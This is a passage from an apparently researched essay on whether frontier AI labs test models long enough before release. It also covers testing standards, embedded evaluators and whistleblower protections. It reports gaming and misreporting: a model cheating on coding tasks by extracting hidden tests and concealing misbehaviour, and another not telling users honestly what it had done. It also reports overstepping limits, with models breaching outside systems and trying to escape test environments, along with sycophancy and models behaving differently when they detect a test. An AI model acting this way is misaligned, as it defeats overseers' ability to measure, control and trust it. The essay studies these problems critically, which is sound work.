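The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

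Another month of the same tests would probably have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and they did. A trial that followed the same people for weeks might have helped by showing that an agreeable model was bad for some of them. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

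Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human checks. That seems right, though a vague feeling that something is off is hard to act on. Testers may have similar feelings about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy. With those changes, the same update might fail its review even if testers had no more time.

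The public found the problem within days, probably because far more people were using the model, and in more ways, than during testing. This is the best argument for iterative deployment, but the approach worked here because the harm was easy to notice and OpenAI could withdraw the update. Iterative deployment would be a poor way to learn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

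### Single questions and long conversations

Tests that grade one reply to one message are cheap to run and easy to compare, but Anthropic warned in November that they may miss problems that build up over a conversation. If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, someone who sent 300 messages in a day would have a 26% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. The real risk could be higher or lower because replies within a conversation are not independent. Each reply is based partly on the earlier ones, so a reply that agrees with a dangerous idea may make later replies more likely to agree with it too.

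A test that asks one question about suicide and checks for a suitable answer cannot reproduce months of conversation, however many times a lab runs it. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that he exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT over several months. They say that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that ChatGPT increasingly validated his suicidal thoughts. Whether OpenAI's testing caused any harm is a separate legal question.

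Anthropic used both single-turn and multi-turn tests on Claude Opus 4.6, but it is unclear how much adding turns improves predictions of overall failure rates. Williams and colleagues generated only one new reply for each conversation, although the earlier part could include many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This supports the simpler method for estimating an average across all users. It is weaker evidence about a small number of very heavy users, whose conversations hardly affect the average.

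### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can also get very different answers from the same results depending on how they score them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

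GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR (2026) published three estimates.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
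|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each of the three ways to score attempts in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

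Running the tasks more times would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would not resolve how METR should count the cheating. To avoid that problem, METR would need tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, or clearer instructions about what the model may do. Writing and checking those takes time, so a longer testing window could help if METR used it to build better tests.

OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which may well be true. Even so, one of the best-known outside tests did not produce a reliable figure. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on long-term trends. OpenAI had a right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

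### Models that recognise tests

Apollo gave less weight to Astra's good behaviour partly because the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests for that reason, more trials measure its test behaviour more precisely without showing how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 can easily tell traditional tests from real use. They gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

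A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the traditional alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 stated in its written reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so these figures don't show that most of the results were wrong.

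A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it has recognized a test either. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. Opus 4.6 commented less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, which would normally be encouraging, but Anthropic said that this unspoken recognition made the improvement hard to interpret.

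METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI might also catch more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. It thinks traditional pre-release testing, however long it lasts, can't settle whether they have, because evaluators would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

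More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues started from real ChatGPT conversations, the rates at which models took the conversation for a test were within 2.6 times those in actual use. They also simulated coding tasks, where the simulated tools have to return plausible results. With a basic simulation, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original codebase, records of past tool use and other aids, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The simulator took repeated rounds of improvement to develop, but a lab can do most of that work before a new model is ready.

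### Has automation made short windows sufficient?

OpenAI defended its short testing of o3 by saying that automation had made the work more efficient, and there is a good deal of truth in that. Labs can run the same automated tests on several snapshots during training, so the last week before launch may be only a small part of the work. Anthropic's final capability assessment of Opus 4.6 used the highest scores from any snapshot, which made it less likely to miss an ability that showed up only in an earlier version.

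Automation can also find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour and concluded that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 launched. That is promising, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better on average than assuming that each problem would be as common as it had been with the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Labs most need forecasts when rates change, and the forecasts did better in those cases.

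These methods work best when a new model resembles the last one. Old conversations contain few examples of people using abilities that earlier models lacked. Automated grading also depends on another model detecting the misbehaviour, often by reading the tested model's reasoning, and that reasoning may become less informative.

Automated tests also become less useful when models do well on nearly all of them. Anthropic could easily rule out a model's ability to automate entry-level AI research if it scored below certain thresholds, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. A faster computer would not have helped, because Anthropic had run out of tests that were hard enough. It therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Their judgement is relevant evidence because they knew the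 work, but 16 people at the company selling the model are a weak substitute for a test.

The same launch shows that automation can create new work for people. Anthropic was short of time and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software evaluating it, according to a critical essay, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Peter Wildeford, whose criticism thezvi quotes, listed this use of the model among his main concerns, along with how much evaluation Claude models do generally. thezvi argued that outside testers had too little time, but said he would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly.

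None of this shows that Opus 4.6 tampered with its tests. Using it for repairs may have made the results more accurate, since broken test software can make a capable model appear to fail. The danger is that people who are short of time, who are also the most likely to ask the model for help, will accept its changes without checking them carefully. A lab could reduce the risk by giving the repairs to an older model it has already tested, but someone would still need time to read the changes.

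## What would count as adequate testing?

Critics who call a launch rushed are judging it against some standard, but they seldom say what it is. Researchers, policy groups and labs have proposed four standards: a minimum number of days, a required list of tests, a safety case that must persuade a reviewer, and independent evaluators with inside access to the lab. None of these would have improved every launch described so far.

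### A minimum number of days

The best-known minimum is the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Charnock and colleagues found no lab that appeared to have given outside evaluators longer. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Twenty business days would have ended around 20 February, so the rule would have delayed the launch by about two weeks. In that time, Apollo could at least have started the experiments it thought it needed. The same rule would probably not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run in the extra days.

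A lab can comply with a minimum number of testing days without giving evaluators much time for useful testing. It can count the days from when they receive an early checkpoint, or leave them waiting for working software. The rule would therefore have to define which version starts the testing period and whether a major change restarts it. But if every change restarted the period, a lab that found a fault late would have a reason not to fix it.

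The main drawback is delay. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and a four-week window would have taken up 40% of that gap, although the lab could have done its own testing at the same time. Lab staff also have to supervise the evaluators for longer.

A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which the government asks developers for access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before the models go to selected "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This maximum limits how long the government can delay a launch, but it doesn't guarantee government testers any time.

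Another option is to set a condition rather than a length of time. OpenAI did this in August when it tightened the security rules for training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A condition avoids idle days, but in this case OpenAI wanted to proceed and also decided when it had met the condition.

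### A required list of tests

Under the second standard, every lab would run the same list of tests and publish its methods, including which version it tested, how many trials it ran and which safeguards were on. In the argument over o3, OpenAI defended not running fine-tuning tests on newer models by saying that no standard required them. If those tests had been on a common list, OpenAI would have had to run them or admit that it hadn't.

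Labs could still choose flattering test conditions. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab may publish results only with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak. Engineers could also train a model on material that resembles the tests. Lists also go out of date, as happened with the hacking benchmark on which Astra scored 100%.

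Running the listed tests would take fairly little work, but keeping the list useful would take specialists a lot of time. They would also have to anticipate which problems to test for. A committee writing the list in early 2025 might well have left out sycophancy, as OpenAI did.

It isn't settled who would write such a list. In September OpenAI called for international standards that set "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The three companies know more about testing these models than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in tests their own models can pass.

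### A safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In a safety case, the developer states what must be true for the system to be safe, breaks that into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for gaps.

Suppose OpenAI had needed to persuade an outside reviewer that Astra rarely attacks systems outside its task and that monitors would catch it if it did. OpenAI could have supported the first claim with its own simulation, in which Astra made no such attacks. The reviewer could have replied that AISI saw them in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and that Apollo thought low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence either way. On the second claim, AISI had not finished testing Astra as an agent. The reviewer might have rejected the case, or accepted it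 only for a small group of customers.

The main advantage of a safety case is that missing evidence counts against the launch. Under OpenAI's actual procedure, Astra launched even though AISI's unfinished tests left a gap in what was known about it.

A safety case would probably have led to the same decision that OpenAI made on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety case that relied on the model following instructions would therefore not have been convincing.

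The developer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so a weak case can still look impressive. A long technical document can also wear a reviewer down. If the reviewer works for the lab, the safety case may add little except paperwork. The lab can't know in advance how much work will satisfy the reviewer, and an overcautious reviewer could hold back a harmless model for months. Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and none of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded defined this well.

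### Evaluators who can see inside the lab

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send prompts and read the model's responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and fine-tune it on their own data. "White-box" access lets them examine and alter everything, including the model's internal state while it runs.

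| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, versions without refusals, and control over filters | Standing instructions, outline of training topics, brief statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Also how the lab ran its internal tests, and the settings for normal use | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
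| 3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and transcripts, the contents of training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the results |

They think labs could offer the second level now. It would help with rare failures, because an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short testing window, but evaluators usually need more time to use it. Some hidden faults are very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has all the documents.

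Labs would take on some risk, because details of filters and fine-tuning could help attackers if they leaked, and an evaluator who works for several labs might carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest secrecy agreements, temporary accounts and secure rooms at the lab, which they think would probably be enough. They based their access levels on public information, so some labs may already give evaluators more access than the paper describes.

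Anthropic has since gone further by giving outside evaluators a permanent place in the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how the models are built.

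METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. No other evaluator has these terms. Some other evaluators get less information but can publish freely, while groups such as SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The approval requirement matters to readers of a system card because a lab that can block unfavourable findings may publish only the reassuring ones.

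OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such an arrangement could have helped with the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI fixed a problem with the safeguards and AISI could not properly test the final configuration. An evaluator working inside the company could have known about the fix in advance and checked OpenAI's own results for the launch version.

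The obvious weakness is the small number of people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he still prefers the arrangement to none. A lab could also hide something among that many documents. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may gradually come to share their views.

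METR can publish its opinion that a launch is premature, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though those examiners work for an authority that can force a bank to act.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants more independent checks on the government's testing. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. Liu also proposes that a federal standards agency publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners"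 who get models early. Such criteria would have helped outsiders judge whether the right organisations received GPT-5.6 when it went first to trusted partners this summer.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense but thinks both would be manageable, since the centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and defence contracts. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but their defence contracts weaken their independence because they would be checking the judgement of agencies they already work for.

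If a lab could adopt only one of the four standards, embedded evaluators would probably add the most, because they could report that the testing days were wasted, the tests were weak or the safety case was poorly supported. Their value would still depend on managers listening to them, or on the public reacting when managers didn't.

### Learning from real use

Defenders of iterative deployment doubt that any amount of testing can find all the important problems before people use a model. They would rather give access to a few people, watch closely, fix what goes wrong and then give access to more. Real use reveals faults that testers didn't think of, and limited access keeps the damage small while the developer learns.

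OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's tests had missed. The behaviour appeared while employees had limited, monitored use of the model. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work instead of judging each action separately. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

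OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." That is hard to dispute, since even OpenAI's realistic simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking. The long-running model is a less convincing example of limiting harm, because some of the model's actions had effects outside the company that OpenAI could not fully undo.

David Robinson thinks this approach has become too dangerous. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him describing iterative deployment as trial and error, which "by its very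 nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also warns there that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He writes that they need "something much closer to perfection the first time", in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. His two main demands, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, are that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields and that they not build significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

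OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had done both. But the September pause came after a model had got round its internet restrictions, and Robinson objects to this pattern of failure followed by repair. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence for its claim, because staff found the faults before any customer had the model.

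Robinson is right that a method based on learning from failures requires some failures to happen. The disagreement is about how bad they could be. Staged access helps little if a single failure is catastrophic. OpenAI has accepted this in principle. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes severe risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable" and promises safeguards against them before release. Robinson thinks models are now capable enough that this caution should apply much more widely.

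The comparison with nuclear power and aviation supports his case less than it first appears to. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learned many of their safety rules from disasters that killed thousands of people. They were not close to perfect the first time either. AI companies can borrow their habits of planning and checking, but not their detailed knowledge of what tends to break. An airliner also stays much the same for years, while labs release new models every few months with abilities nobody fully predicted.

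Layers of protection may also work less well for AI. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards, and each misses one such action in 100. If they fail independently, one in a million gets through. But a model that has learned to recognise monitoring might get past all three for the same reason, which could raise the figure to nearly one in 100. Engineers in other industries also worry about shared causes of failure, but an AI model, unlike their equipment, might look for ways round the safeguards.

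Aircraft makers use a form of iterative deployment, since they fly prototypes with test crews before carrying passengers. The main difference is that an outside regulator decides when passengers can board. This is the most useful part of Robinson's comparison. Labs could adopt it without achieving perfection, by continuing to release models in stages but letting someone outside the lab decide when to move to the next one.

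### Is release the right place to start?

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation breached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A longer wait before release would not have prevented either company's incidents, because the testing caused the harm.

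More testing can increase this kind of risk. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would produce about 15 more attempts. Testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so the test environment has to be secure before they begin.

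Labs therefore need standards for at least three decisions: whether to continue training, whether to let employees use the model, and whether to release it. The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires cover the last two. During training, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier models should have no live internet access. Employees later give the model wider access to company systems, so its own behaviour matters more. Yet under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under new laws, OpenAI assesses released models but still assesses internally used models only in some cases.

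OpenAI's September proposal would apply safety cases to the first of these decisions. A lab would need evidence of three kinds, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- Alignment: staff and AI agents clean the training data so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. The lab also tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets limits that block further progress. Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to disguise it.
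- Containment: the lab repeatedly attacks its own test environments to find weaknesses, and keeps records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: a live system watches for misbehaviour, alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run.

The proposal does not cover internal use or release. OpenAI admits that it would struggle to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that these and its other new requirements were slowing its releases. thezvi thought the full proposal would be far better than current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough. The proposal also has the same weakness as any safety case that the developer reviews itself.

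These precautions require more computing and delay some research. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff also had to pause some research until they could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

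A model that can carry out a cyberattack can do a lot in an hour. After the September failure, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). The system makes it faster to stop a model, but someone or something still has to notice the problem and give the order.

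On 30 November, OpenAI proposed an even earlier check, Anews reported, requiring developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's capability with a combination of perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If a threshold depended on such a score, each lab would need an independent evaluator with enough access to check it.

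## How can staff raise concerns, and what protects them?

Whatever testing standard a lab adopts, someone inside has to speak up when testing is unfinished. Suppose a tester at a large lab thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing, and the launch is ten days away. She can go to her manager, the safety reviewers, an anonymous reporting line, the board, a regulator or the press. Her manager and the reviewers can act quickly, but they answer to the people who set the launch date. Regulators and reporters are independent of the lab, but going to them is riskier for her, and the model may be released before her report has any effect.

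### Routes inside the lab

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) advises staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions, such as launch meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that the same team manages. OpenAI set up the line in April 2024, according to its web page on the policy.

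OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it classifies her complaint as "misconduct" or as an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking company policy on AI testing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that a model could cause harm, and OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming and in the launch process. OpenAI sets no timetable for these concerns and says its review is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

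A tester who asks for two more weeks is raising a safety concern, so the review of her request would have no deadline. OpenAI also lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, so even breaking a rule may not count as misconduct unless it was deliberate. Her best chance is probably to get her concern to the Safety Advisory Group before it makes its recommendation, since the group can ask for more tests.

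OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and its definition includes subtle forms such as isolating a person from colleagues. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so if a tester's reviews get worse after she objects, the company could argue that this isn't retaliation. Staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, but OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct.

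AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had sent OpenAI's leadership detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging how well OpenAI had followed its advice.

Anthropic has published less. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic had a fuller whistleblowing policy but had not made it public. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which AIWI describes as partial.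 In it, Anthropic states that the law protects staff who report such breaches internally, but AIWI still wanted to know which law.

The anonymous channel may not suit the tester, because Anthropic's scaling policy sets no minimum testing period that her managers could have violated. She could use the general forum or write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve relevant releases. Since October she has also been able to talk to the METR employees who work inside the company. Anthropic told its staff to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. METR can publish its conclusions, so this is an unusually strong route for someone who doubts her managers will listen.

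The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind told the institute's researchers it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly a tester there would get an answer to a complaint, or whether anyone outside her management would see it.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. A lab that tests a model for four days may not have broken any law, or even its own rules, so these laws may not protect a tester who is fired for saying that four days were too few. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes this argument about AI risks generally, since many of the dangers that worry staff are not yet illegal.

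She might be able to use an older law if someone also made a false statement about the testing. For example, if managers told investors that the lab had finished tests it had not run, she could report suspected fraud to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) also points to the False Claims Act, which lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and possibly receive part of the money recovered. Both routes require her to show deception, so neither covers a manager's honest but bad decision.

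### California, the European Union and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects them if they report breaches of the act itself. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

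The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or another covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The tester would probably qualify because of her job. A product engineer who noticed the same gap would not, and neither would an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a suspected breach of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

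Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an injunction, and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule could matter a great deal because an employer can nearly always find another reason to fire someone.

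The tester would still have to connect the two missing weeks of testing to a catastrophe. She would have a reasonable argument if the unfinished work was an assessment of whether the model could help make a virus, but probably not if it concerned sycophancy or the model's responses in conversations about suicide, however serious the harm to individual users.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people but still protects only reports about breaches of law. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, and it covers suspected breaches of EU law even if it is unclear how the law applies. In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for anonymous reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. A tester in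 Europe might find it easier to show a possible breach, since she could point to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

The directive also protects some people who go to the press, which SB 53 doesn't do. An employee can make her concerns public if she has already reported them and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would probably expose her to retaliation or lead someone to destroy evidence. A tester who called a reporter as soon as her manager dismissed her concerns would usually not be protected.

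| Formal route | What the tester must report | When she hears back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | A breach of law, or an intentional breach of company policy | Receipt within 2 business days, update within 30 days |
| OpenAI, safety concern | A good-faith worry about harm | No fixed time |
| SB 53, anonymous internal channel | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Monthly updates |
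| EU directive, internal report | A suspected breach of EU law | Receipt within 7 days, feedback within 3 months |

None of these timetables would reliably get her an answer before a launch ten days away. The procedures suit someone who wants to put a failure on record or avoid losing her job. A lab that wanted staff concerns to affect launches would need a much faster procedure, such as a rule that a safety reviewer must answer any written objection before release.

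The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people than California's law does. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. This last category could include launching a model after testers warned of a particular danger. The bill does not require the company to have broken a law or the employee to work in risk assessment.

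Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. It would not reward her for reporting, whereas the SEC's programme can pay whistleblowers.

Congress has not passed the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which the Senate referred to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support. According to Legal 500, Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

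A draft House bill from June 2026 also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Whether staff in California would gain or lose protection under the bill depends on whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions would stay in force.

### The contracts of 2024

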